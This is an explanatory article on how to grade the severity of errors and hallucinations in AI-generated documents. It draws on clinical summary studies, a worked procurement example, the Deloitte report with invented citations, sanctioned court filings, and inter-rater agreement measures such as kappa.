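Moramarco and colleagues instead drew their line at medico-legal liability. This often, but not always, gives the same answer as a test based on treatment. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to come back if the pain gets worse, and the note leaves this out. The patient heard the advice, so his care may not change. But if he comes to harm and sues, the omission could matter a great deal. A hospital's lawyer and its doctors could reasonably grade it differently.

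Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used a finer scale of potential harm. Doctors identified the errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, and a senior emergency physician then scored each error from 0 to 7:

- **0:** no potential for harm
- **1:** emotional distress or inconvenience
- **2:** additional treatment
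- **3:** temporary harm
- **4:** permanent harm
- **5:** lifelong injury or disfigurement
- **6:** severe permanent harm
- **7:** death

The researchers adapted the scale from one that US hospitals use for actual harm, rewording it to cover harm that an error could cause. Levels 4 and 5 are hard to separate because both definitions include lifelong injury. The average score across all errors was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or higher.

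Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so omissions look worse here, which seems to contradict Asgari and colleagues. Definitions might explain part of the gap, because Williams and colleagues counted a statement that contradicts the source as an inaccuracy and kept "hallucination" for information with no counterpart in the source. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, but the researchers list only 10 of them against 48 hallucinations. Pooling the two gives an average of about 0.47, still below the average for omissions.

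The source texts probably explain more. The original notes had blanks where hospital staff had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 filled some of these in, which accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations. An ordinary hospital note would not have such blanks.

An average also hides the most serious errors. The worst error, a hallucination, scored 6. The model filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The two errors that scored 4 were omissions, and one left out the fact that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes. A hospital would learn more from the number of errors at each level, reported separately for hallucinations and omissions, than from either average.

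### Correct claims and important claims

Many evaluations of factual text do not grade errors by severity. They break an answer into short claims, check each claim against a trusted source and report the share that the source supports. Researchers call this share factual precision, which is a property of the text, unlike the precision of a validator.

Counting all claims equally can give a useless answer a high score. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of someone who asks how many planets the solar system has. A long answer might begin with "nine" and then describe the planets correctly. If it makes 20 claims and only the number is wrong, its factual precision is 95%. Precision would also be 95% if the only error were swapping the positions of Earth and Venus, but the person would then have the right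 number.

The researchers tested this on 6,733 questions. A language model wrote an answer to each one, then produced one version without the most important piece of information and another with that piece falsified. For instance, one answer about the tribe of the Native American leader Geronimo changed "Apache" to "Sioux" and left the rest alone. A model also labelled the claims in each answer by importance, calling them "vital" if the answer to the question depended on them. The results for questions with a single right answer were as follows:

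| Measure | Original answer | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims that were supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims that were supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts that the answer covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered ordinary factual precision by only six points, mostly because the average response contained 22 claims. One false claim among 22 should lower precision by about 4.5 points. The same change lowered precision by 24 points when the researchers counted only vital claims, because the average response had only about four.

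Removing the key information did not lower factual precision, because an answer cannot be wrong about something it leaves out. Only the last measure fell sharply. It counts how many facts the answer includes from a list of those a good answer should contain. Factual precision therefore cannot detect omissions, even with carefully weighted claims.

Checking whether any vital claim was unsupported best separated the true answers from the false ones, but 45% of the unaltered answers also failed this check. Some of these probably contained real errors, while others may have failed because the reference material lacked the fact or the checking model was wrong. A gate based on this check would hold back nearly half of the ordinary answers.

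Importance labels also helped much less with open-ended requests, such as for someone's biography. The model labelled 11 of 29 claims as vital, and falsifying one lowered the supported share of vital claims from 82.7% to 75.4%. The share for all claims had a similar drop, from 83.6% to 78.8%. A biography has no single claim that everything else depends on. Many business reports will have the same problem unless the grader knows which decision the report is meant to support.

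#### Weighting the claims

Instead of discarding the less important claims, an evaluator can give each claim a weight. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, define a weighted version of factual precision:

weighted precision = sum of the weights of the correct claims ÷ sum of the weights of all claims

Their example is a question about the largest ethnic minority in China, which is the Zhuang. One answer names the Zhuang but gives their population as over 18 million when it is over 19 million. The other names the Han, who are the majority, and then describes them correctly. Each answer makes four claims, one of them false, so both have an ordinary precision of 75%. Suppose the claim that names the group has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1:

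right group, wrong population: (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 83%

wrong group: (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 50%

The result depends on the weights, which are invented in this calculation. Ning and colleagues set their weights by having several strong language models answer the same question and giving more weight to claims that more of the models make. They report that the weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments, where 1 would be perfect.

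The approach is sensible for encyclopaedic questions but less suited to grading hallucinations. Few other models are likely to make the same false claim, so a simple count of mentions would give an invented side effect very little weight, even if a doctor might act on it. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open and suggest that it may depend on the topic and users' priorities.

Omissions can have weights as well. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, collect the facts that an answer could have included and have a language model rate each one from 1 to 5, once for relevance to the question and once for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

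importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = sum of the importance of the facts covered ÷ sum of the importance of all the facts

The evaluator chooses α and β. If both are 0.5, a fact with a relevance of 5 and a salience of 3 has an importance of 0.75. A fact rated 1 for both relevance and salience has an importance of zero, so leaving it out carries no penalty.

A claim's importance to the question is different from its importance to the reader. Suppose a woman asks what time of day to take a tablet. The answer correctly tells her to take it in the morning, but falsely adds that the tablet is safe in pregnancy. A system that weights claims by relevance might almost ignore the second claim because it is peripheral to her question, even though it is the most dangerous claim in the answer if she is pregnant.

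### How confidently a model invents

A different kind of scale grades the manner in which a model makes things up. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested three small models that answer questions about images. They generated 600 pictures in which the relevant detail was missing or illegible, such as a name badge with blurred lettering. Any specific answer therefore had to be invented. A separate language model, which did not see the pictures, graded the answers on five levels:

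1. The model refuses to give the detail.
2. It describes the object, for instance as a badge, without giving the detail.
3. It gives a vague, partial or hedged guess.
4. It confidently gives one specific answer.
5. It gives an elaborate or structured invention.

The researchers worded each question in five ways, from a neutral enquiry to an order that forbade refusal. The average grade rose markedly when they asked the model to copy out the name instead of asking whether it was visible. Some of that rise may come from the wording, because the first version asked only for a yes or a no, which left no room for an invented name. Each model's average fell at some point as the wording became more forceful, so more pressure did not always produce worse answers.

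Levels 1 and 2 of this "severity" scale describe good behaviour, with no hallucination. Level 3 includes hedged guesses, which are errors but not hallucinations if the reader can see the doubt. The scale also doesn't account for how the answer will be used. An invented time on a watch in an advertisement and an invented name on a security badge would both be level 4, although a guard might open a door because of the name.

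### Four meanings of severity

These scales use "severity" or a similar word for four different properties. Asgari and colleagues, Williams and colleagues, and Moramarco and colleagues grade the consequence of an error, but disagree about which consequences count. The translators in the study by Freitag and colleagues graded distance from a correct text. Wanner, Ning, Jafari and their colleagues measure how central a claim is to the question or topic. Hong and colleagues grade how confident and detailed the invention is.

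The four can rank the same errors in different orders. Suppose a doctor asks an AI system to write a letter on whether a patient needs treatment for high blood pressure, and the clinic treats anyone with a reading of 140 or more. The grades below are illustrative.

| Error in the letter | Consequence | Distance from the truth | Centrality to the question | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reading as 138 when it was 142 | Critical | Small | High | High |
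| States that the patient has no allergies when she is allergic to penicillin | Critical | Large | Low | High |
| Mentions a holiday in Spain that she never took | Minor | Large | Low | High |
| Suggests that her mother "may have had a stroke", which nobody mentioned | Major | Large | Medium | Low |

A scale based on distance would rank the blood pressure reading as the mildest of the four errors, even though that error reverses the decision. A scale based on centrality would rate the reading as severe, but the allergy as no more severe than the holiday. A scale based on confidence would not separate the first three errors.

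Only consequence matches the definition of severity as the harm that would follow if the intended reader relied on the error. It is also the hardest of the four to judge from the text, because a person or a program must also know who will read the letter and what that reader will decide. A program can estimate distance by comparing the letter with its source, centrality by comparing it with the question, and confidence from the wording alone.

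Centrality can still show a reviewer where to look first, as long as someone also checks for dangerous side remarks. Confidence affects how easy an error is to detect. Neither can replace a severity grade. An LLM judge told only to rate "severity" might rate any of the four properties, so its instructions should name the reader, the decision and the harm in question.

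## Writing a severity scale for one kind of work product

An organisation needs a separate severity scale for each kind of work product it relies on, because different work products inform different decisions. A scale written for a doctor reading clinical notes is little use to a buyer reading a report on which supplier to hire. The first step in writing a scale is to name the reader and the decision they will make, and the last is to choose who settles disputes about grades.

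An invented example shows how the steps work. A company wants to buy a payroll service and has offers from suppliers A and B. Both seem to meet its requirements, so the cheaper offer should win. An AI system drafts a procurement report with 200 checkable claims and recommends B, at £1.2m against £1.6m for A. The report has six errors:

1. It gives B's cost as £1.2m, but B's offer says £2.1m.
2. It states that both suppliers comply with a data-storage regulation that does not exist.
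3. In a background passage on outsourcing, it cites a real study for a claim that the study does not make.
4. It gets the year of B's founding wrong by one.
5. It leaves out B's £250,000 penalty for ending the contract early.
6. It states that B had "no outages in 2025". This is true, but B's service only began that December.

Someone who counted only false claims would find four among the 200 and call the report 98% accurate. They would miss the omission, because it is not one of the 200 claims, and the sentence about outages, because it is true.

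### Name the reader and the decision

The scale should open with a sentence such as "The head of procurement uses this report to choose between suppliers A and B." With a vaguer opening, such as "Management uses this report to inform purchasing", a grader has no specific decision to test an error against.

Many work products have more than one reader. The finance team may take its budget from the procurement report, and a lawyer may draft the contract from it. The scale should list every reader the organisation expects, and an error should get the highest grade it would have for any of them. If the report later goes to an unlisted reader, such as an auditor, the old grades may no longer be right.

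Some documents, such as a general market overview, are not meant to support one particular decision. For these, the scale can name the two or three decisions they usually inform. If it names none, graders can apply only the half of the critical error definition that covers serious harm.

### List how a false statement could change the decision

The easiest way to make this list is to work backwards from the decision. The head of procurement would choose A if she learned that B cost more, failed a mandatory requirement or could not deliver the service. A second list covers damage that does not change her choice, such as a wrong budget or a contract with terms she would have negotiated.

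When the decision depends on a number, the list should include the margin. In the draft, B is £400,000 cheaper than A. Understating B's cost by £300,000 would still leave B cheaper, but the actual error is £900,000, which makes A cheaper. If the two offers were £10,000 apart, an error of £20,000 could be critical.

The writers of the scale must also choose whether to grade an error by its worst credible consequence or its most likely one. Suppose the head of procurement will most likely skim past the invented regulation, but the lawyer could credibly write it into the contract, which would be worse. Grading by the most likely consequence produces fewer serious grades and gives a better idea of average harm. But it also mixes likelihood with severity, so the grade doesn't reflect a consequence that is rare but disastrous.

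The worst credible consequence is the better choice for most scales, as long as the scale limits what counts as credible. Without a limit, a grader could link even a wrong founding year to the company's bankruptcy. One workable way to set the limit is to have the grader write down the steps from the error to the harm, using only things the named reader might ordinarily do. If a step needs a second, unrelated mistake, the consequence is too remote.

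### Write a test question for each level

A two-level scale is quick to apply and suits a process with only two outcomes, such as holding or releasing a document. However, its upper level covers a very wide range of errors, as it did when doctors used one grade for every error that could change a patient's care. A scale with five or more levels records harm in finer detail, which helps a team that studies hundreds of errors a month, but its definitions must be distinct enough for graders to tell the levels apart. In the eight-point scale for emergency summaries, two neighbouring levels both mentioned lifelong injury.

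Three levels are a reasonable start. Reiter notes that Schmidtová and colleagues rated errors in tourism texts as having high, medium or low business impact. A scale should have no more levels than the organisation has different responses to an error. If two levels lead to the same review by the same person, they can be one level.

For the procurement report, graders could ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

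- **Critical:** If the reader believed this, could she choose the wrong supplier, or could anyone suffer serious harm?
- **Major:** Would she be materially wrong about something she will use, such as the price, the terms, the law or the supplier's record?
- **Minor:** Can the grader say with confidence that she would do nothing differently?

If the answer to all three is "no", the grader does not know enough to grade the error and should pass it to whoever settles disputes. Without the third question, graders would mark every error that nobody had thought about as "minor".

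Graders should imagine correcting one error at a time while leaving the rest of the draft as it is. Otherwise the wrong price, which by itself makes B the wrong choice, would affect how they grade everything else. The six errors then come out as follows:

| Error | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B's cost is £1.2m instead of £2.1m | Critical | At the true price, A is cheaper and should win |
| The regulation does not exist | Major | The reader is wrong about the law, but the regulation does not favour either supplier |
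| The study does not make the background claim | Minor | Nothing in the choice or the contract depends on the claim |
| The founding year is off by one | Minor | The reader would do nothing differently |
| The termination penalty is missing | Major | She would budget and negotiate differently but still choose B |
| "No outages in 2025" covers one month at most | Major | She would think B had a year's record of reliability |

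The last grade applies only if the company does not require a record of reliable service. If it required twelve months without an outage, B would not qualify, and the same sentence would be a critical error.

### Add anchor examples

An anchor example is an error with an agreed grade that graders can compare new errors with. Anchors are most useful in pairs, one on either side of the boundary between two grades. For instance, the wrong founding year is minor, but it would be critical if the company required suppliers to have ten years in business and B had only nine. The invented regulation is major if the report says both suppliers comply with it, and critical if the report uses it to rule out A.

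Such pairs stop graders from grading by the kind of error alone, for example by calling every invented source major. They also show which fact about the decision changed the grade. A team can start with made-up pairs and replace them with real errors as it finds them in its own reports.

### Rule on omissions, repeated errors and misleading truths

Graders can use the same questions for an omission if they replace "if the reader believed this" with "if the reader did not know this". They also need a list of what the document must contain, which for procurement might include the full price, the contract length, the penalties and the supplier's record. The list makes it clear that the missing termination penalty is an omission and that leaving out the colour of B's logo is not.

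When a statement is true but misleading, graders should write down what the reader would conclude and grade that conclusion. They can then treat a false conclusion, such as "B ran for all of 2025 without an outage", like any other false claim.

The scale also needs a rule for inferences. A reader's comment under Reiter's post gives a medical example. If the source records type 1 diabetes, a summary may call the patient insulin-dependent, because that follows from the diagnosis, but it would need separate support to say this of a patient with type 2 diabetes. A rule based on this example would allow only inferences that hold in every ordinary case.

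If the £1.2m figure appears in the summary, a table and the conclusion, the reader has one false belief, so graders should record one critical error and three places to correct. They should grade that error by the place where it does the most damage. Separate errors can also add up. For example, the report might omit a £250,000 set-up fee as well as the £250,000 penalty, when the company expects to leave early and pay both. Neither amount alone closes the £400,000 gap between the suppliers, but together they make B £100,000 more expensive. After grading each error, graders should ask the critical question again about all of them together.

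### Decide who settles disputes and who may lower a grade

The person who settles disputes should understand the decision and not gain from a low grade. For the procurement report, that could be an experienced buyer who did not commission the draft. The supplier of the AI system and the employee who must deliver the report by Friday are poor choices. A single expert rules quickly and consistently, but that person's blind spots affect every grade. A panel reduces that risk but takes longer, so it may be worth reserving for disputes about critical errors. The higher grade should stand until someone rules. Each ruling can become a new anchor.

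A grader can correctly lower a grade later because of new information, such as the discovery that the company has already excluded B for another reason, provided that the record keeps the old grade, the new one and the reason for the change. The grader should not lower it just because a person will review the document anyway, since the lower grade would become a reason for a lighter review.

### The Deloitte report

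In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which a computer system penalises job seekers who do not meet their obligations. The government had growing doubts about whether some payments had been cancelled legally. Deloitte could not assure the government that the system's automated decisions were valid, as Brookes reported in *‘Failure on top of failure’*.

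The 237-page report appeared in July 2025, and Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at the University of Sydney, soon noticed sources that did not exist. The corrected version no longer contains a made-up quotation from a federal judge or several nonexistent works, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. (The price in that title is in US dollars.)

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the review, later released its correspondence about the errors (DEWR, 2025). In it, the department passed on a journalist's list of faulty references. Two were books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. Another was an article that apparently did not exist. The last was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. Deloitte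 had used it to justify a principle of software design, but the journalist pointed out that Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). At the end of the project, staff had used AI for two "publishing related tasks", shortening the summary of a court case and completing citations to fit a style guide. They reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Readers of a legal review rely on its account of court cases and its footnotes, however small the editing job, but a manager who graded the risk by task would probably have rated both tasks low because they sound clerical. The missed errors also show why an expected review is a poor reason to lower a grade.

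The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's original value of about A$440,000. Its spokesperson later confirmed the refund to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives.

The department was less consistent about the recommendations. In September 2025 DEWR wrote to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". Deloitte replied that its corrections did not change the findings or recommendations. By October the department's spokesperson was telling CFO Dive that the "substance" of the review remained. DEWR's current web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), states that the department has begun work on the urgent actions. It also records another set of corrections in February 2026.

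Rudge disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust the recommendations, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). He also noticed that Deloitte had replaced some of the invented references with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on any particular evidence (Infinity Compliance, *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*).

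If Rudge is right, the fact that the recommendations stayed the same after the corrections is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. When an author reaches a conclusion first and adds sources afterwards, removing a source will never change the conclusion. Graders should therefore consider what the reader would have done had she known the support was missing, rather than whether the author would still make the same recommendation, because the author has an interest in the answer.

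On the three-grade scale, the nonexistent books look major because they gave the department a false idea of how much legal scholarship supported the analysis. The five citations of one book count as one error in five places, unless they supported different claims. The wrong title for Carney's article would be minor by itself, since the journal, year and issue were correct and a reader could still find the article. Citing it for an unrelated design principle is more serious if the department gave weight to that citation.

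The invented quotation is at least a major error. ESG Post's *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated errors in report* quotes Rudge's objection that Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that relied on the report. The error was critical if the misstatement could have led officials to impose unlawful penalties. To decide, a grader would need to know what the passage led officials to believe about their legal duties, and the public correspondence doesn't include enough information to determine that.

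### Invented cases in a court filing

In June 2025, a lawyer in a trademark dispute asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claims against his client, Affable Avenue. Of the 60 cases cited in his brief, 14 did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself.

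In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered the lawyer to explain. Failla wrote that his response attributed a quotation to a real judgment that did not contain it, and that the words came from an article on a law firm's website. He then submitted a further brief that cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026 Failla struck out the submissions of his client, Affable, and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. National Law Review reports that in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the false citations.

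The later brief cited a nonexistent case in place of a real one that did concern the state law under discussion. Both sides had already cited the real case correctly, so the judge could easily have found it. Judged only by its effect on the legal argument, the error was minor or perhaps major. But it came after an explicit warning, and Failla gave the greatest weight to the lawyer's continuing pattern of false citations in choosing the sanction.

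Another New York judge treated an invented case very differently. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation suit, a lawyer cited a nonexistent ruling about fee motions. Judge Margo Brodie found in October 2026 that he had broken the rule requiring lawyers to verify their authorities, but she let stand a junior judge's decision to give him only a warning. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) attributes the outcome largely to the fact that she could overturn that decision only if it was clearly wrong.

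Grading by outcome would rate the invented case in *Mercante* nearly harmless and the ones in *Flycatcher* critical, but a person checking either brief before filing could not have known how the judge would react. A scale for court filings could instead rate an invented authority critical if the client's main argument depends on it or the court has already warned the lawyer, and major otherwise. A checker could know both of these things before filing.

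The filing also shows why the list of readers matters. The client relied on the brief for its defence, but Judge Failla did not rely on the false cases, so a scale that listed only the judge might seem to show no harm.

### Is an error minor if it only destroys trust?

Damage to trust is harder to grade on a severity scale. If Deloitte's recommendations were sound all along, as the firm maintains, the main damage was to trust. The firm's chief executive acknowledged as much when Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and referred to its "position of trust". By December, finance officials were checking the quality of the firm's other government work and the partner responsible was leaving, according to an Australian Financial Review article reposted in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

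One answer is that such an error is still minor. Graders set severity by assuming that the reader relies on the error, whereas trust falls only when somebody discovers the error. If lost trust raised the grade, the most visible errors would tend to get the highest grades, and a misspelled client name on the cover could outrank a wrong price on page 90.

The other answer is that part of a report's value is that readers can trust it. Nobody at the department could recheck all 237 pages, so officials had to judge the rest by the parts they could check. DEWR had commissioned the review to get independent advice "underpinned by clear evidence". Once officials doubted the evidence, the report was less useful for that purpose, even if every recommendation was correct.

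The second answer is more convincing for invented sources, partly because they do harm before anyone discovers them. A reader who sees a footnote assumes that somebody found and read the source. If the claim matters to her, an invented source materially misleads her about the evidence for it, so the error is already major. A spelling mistake doesn't mislead her this way and can stay minor, with a high priority for repair.

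For documents whose main purpose is to provide assurance or to persuade a court, the scale can also rate an error as at least major if a reader who discovered it would have good reason to reject the whole document. A typing error would not meet this test, even if some readers would reject a report over it. In the procurement report, one misused study in a background passage would not meet it either, but several invented studies probably would.

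### Whether the reader notices

The objection in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, that harm depends on whether the reader notices an error, applies to severity scales too. The paper's alternative to labelling the text is a questionnaire for people who have just used a language model. It has ten statements in five pairs, covering factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. One statement in each pair is favourable and the other unfavourable. People rate each from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and each pair produces a score:

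pair score = (rating of favourable statement − rating of unfavourable statement) ÷ 4

The overall score is the average of the five pair scores and runs from −1 to +1. In the main study, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots, which gave 386 evaluations. They asked questions whose answers they could check, and trick questions, such as ones about nonexistent people. They were happier with the chatbots' factual accuracy, which averaged 0.34, than with their sources (0.18) or presentation (0.09). The trick questions probably lowered all the scores, so the figures do not describe ordinary use.

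The questionnaire measures what readers perceive, and the paper states that a reader cannot report an error she does not detect. Suppose the head of procurement believes that B costs £1.2m. She agrees that the report was factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that it often contained false information (−2). The score for factual accuracy is (1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.75, which is high even though she is about to choose the wrong supplier because of the report.

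Anyone writing a severity scale can answer the objection by specifying the reader they have in mind. For example, the rating "critical for a head of procurement who believes the stated price" describes both the text and its reader.

The assumed reader may still differ from the real one. The head of procurement might know the market well enough to see at once that £1.2m is too low, while her deputy would believe it. Interviewing both, or testing them with planted errors, would show what each notices. If the deputy sometimes makes the decision, the scale should then name him as its reader.

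## How consistently people and models assign severity

Two people may apply the same written scale differently. If one buyer grades the procurement report's claim about outages as major and a colleague grades it as critical, a gate that blocks only critical errors will block the report only if the colleague does the grading. Researchers have measured how often people and language models disagree on severity, and often find only moderate agreement.

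### How teams organise grading

Grading usually takes two steps, first marking the faulty passage and describing the error, then assigning a severity. A team that merges the steps cannot tell whether two people disagreed about severity or one of them missed the error. People often notice different errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-generated X-ray reports, and only 74 of the 369 corrections came from more than one of them.

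To test agreement on severity alone, graders must grade the same list of marked errors without seeing each other's answers. They should also not know which system wrote the text. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), three radiologists graded wrong answers without knowing how the models had performed, and their majority grade was used. In *HALAS* (2026), a study of speech transcription, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues gave each recording to two annotators and had a third person settle their differences. Grading everything once and only a sample twice takes less work. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did this with 114 potentially harmful recommendations.

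Settling a dispute produces a final grade but hides the disagreement, so teams should calculate agreement from the original grades.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two graders gave the same grade. It can look good by luck when one answer is very common. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, judged whether errors planted in medical answers would change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 answers and agreed on 81 of them, or 69.2%. But the reviewers said "yes" 80.3% of the time. Two people answering at random, each with that share of "yes" answers, would agree almost as often:

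chance agreement = 0.803² + 0.197² = 0.684

Kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the clinical reviewers, kappa works out at about 0.03.

With three grades, the calculation needs a table of who gave what. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions from clinical notes, a clinician graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. The study compared these grades with the joint grades of two language models:

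| Models' grade | Clinician: critical | Clinician: supporting | Clinician: peripheral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Supporting | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Peripheral | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |

The clinician and the models agreed on 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 facts. Chance agreement comes from multiplying the matching totals:

observed agreement = 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70

chance agreement = (7 × 4 + 7 × 11 + 6 × 5) ÷ 20² = 0.34

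kappa = (0.70 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.55

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so confusing critical with supporting lowers the score less than confusing critical with peripheral. All six disagreements here were one grade apart. If each gets half credit, observed agreement rises to 0.85, chance agreement rises to 0.595, and weighted kappa is 0.63. With only 20 facts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.86.

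A gate that blocks critical errors depends only on whether each fact is graded critical. On that question, the clinician and the models agree on 15 of the 20 facts, chance agreement is 0.59, and kappa falls to 0.39. The clinician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades. Most of the disagreements that earned half credit in weighted kappa were between critical and the next grade down, which a gate would treat differently.

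For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items, and the rest comes from the raters. A value of 1 means that raters give identical scores. Averaging several raters makes the result more reliable, because some of their individual quirks cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the improvement from *r*, the reliability of one rater:

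reliability of the average of *k* raters = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A published agreement figure can therefore be high even when individual raters are inconsistent. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians answered questions about the layout and correctness of AI summaries. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, but the intraclass correlation was 0.945. The study attributes part of the gap to the large share of "yes" answers. Averaging across raters may also explain much of it, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.946 for 31 raters with an individual reliability of 0.36. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that plans to have one doctor check each summary.

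### How far people agree

Translators have graded errors as major or minor for years, and they still disagree a great deal. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent annotations of the same translations. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, treating one annotator's marks as the right answer for another's. An error counted as a match if the marked passages overlapped:

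| Translations | Same passage, any severity | Same passage, both major | Same passage, both minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language pairs from a 2023 competition | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The scores in the last two columns reflect agreement on both the location and the severity of errors, so they do not isolate disagreement about severity. The low scores in the first column show that annotators disagreed about where the errors were. Major errors were not always easier to agree on than minor ones, and had the lower score across the 70 language pairs.

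Almaghout and colleagues also measured how closely annotators agreed on the number of major and minor errors in each passage, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa. Nearly all the results were below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The researchers doubt that this minimum is realistic for such a subjective task.

Clinicians also disagree, including about whether there is an error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), kappa between physicians on that question was 0.26. On severity, *When Rubrics Fail* traces most of the disagreement to four kinds of error: invented evidence, overconfident wording, additional diagnoses, and treating a case as more urgent than it is. Invented evidence may leave the treatment unchanged while making the doctor trust it more, so its severity is hard to grade only by whether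 management would change. Deloitte's invented sources raised the same difficulty.

Without those four kinds, the reviewers agreed on 84% of the answers. That figure overstates agreement because the researchers removed the categories after seeing where people disagreed. Still, many reviewers agreed that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds could change a patient's care, and these are among the most important errors for a clinical gate to stop.

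### ERRORQUAKE

*ERRORQUAKE* tests both people and models on a much finer scale, with nine steps from 0 to 4 in half points. In the study, 21 openly downloadable models answered 10,000 questions in eight subjects. A score of 1 is for a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, such as someone's middle name. A score of 2 is for a wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on, such as the year of a major event. A score of 4 is for a largely invented answer, such as one describing a nonexistent statute.

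Three people scored a sample of 519 answers without knowing which model had written them. LLM judges scored the full set, normally with two judges per answer. The intraclass correlations were as follows:

| Graders | One grader | Average of the graders |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Two LLM judges | 0.374 | 0.545 |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, about ten such judges would be needed to match the average of three people, and only if the judges made independent mistakes. The comparison probably favours people, because the 519 answers they graded were chosen to cover five bands of severity, and intraclass correlation tends to be higher when the items differ more.

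The judges also tended to grade too harshly. A person rechecked 340 answers that judges had scored 2 and found that 114, or 33.5%, deserved 0 or 0.5. The paper calls these overcalls and reports a 13.7% rate for human raters at the same score. Judges marked down correct answers for containing caveats, for rounding a number, or for using "emperor" where the reference answer had "king".

In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a person had scored 2.5 or higher, but the published percentages imply that there were only two such answers. The judges gave scores that high to eleven answers.

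#### Do models with equal error rates differ in severity?

To test its main claim, that models with equal error rates can differ in severity, the paper borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors with severity *m* or more) = *a* − *b* × *m*

Here *a* reflects the total number of errors, and *b* is how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer if *b* is 1, but only about three times rarer if *b* is 0.5, so a low *b* should be a warning sign. The paper reports that 85 of the 210 pairs of models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b*.

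Its leading example does not support the claim well. The error counts below come from the paper's appendix and use the judges' scores:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *b* | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| Error rate | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Errors scored 2.5 or more, per million questions | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Errors scored 3 or more, per million questions | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Errors scored 3.5 or more, per million questions | 501 | 752 |

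DeepSeek's lower *b* suggests that it makes relatively more severe errors, but the two models make the same number of errors scored 3 or more, and Ministral makes more at the other two thresholds. One likely reason is that the paper fits *b* to a different part of the scale for each model. In the paper's full results, DeepSeek's value covers all errors scored 0.5 or more, while Ministral's covers only those scored 2.5 or more.

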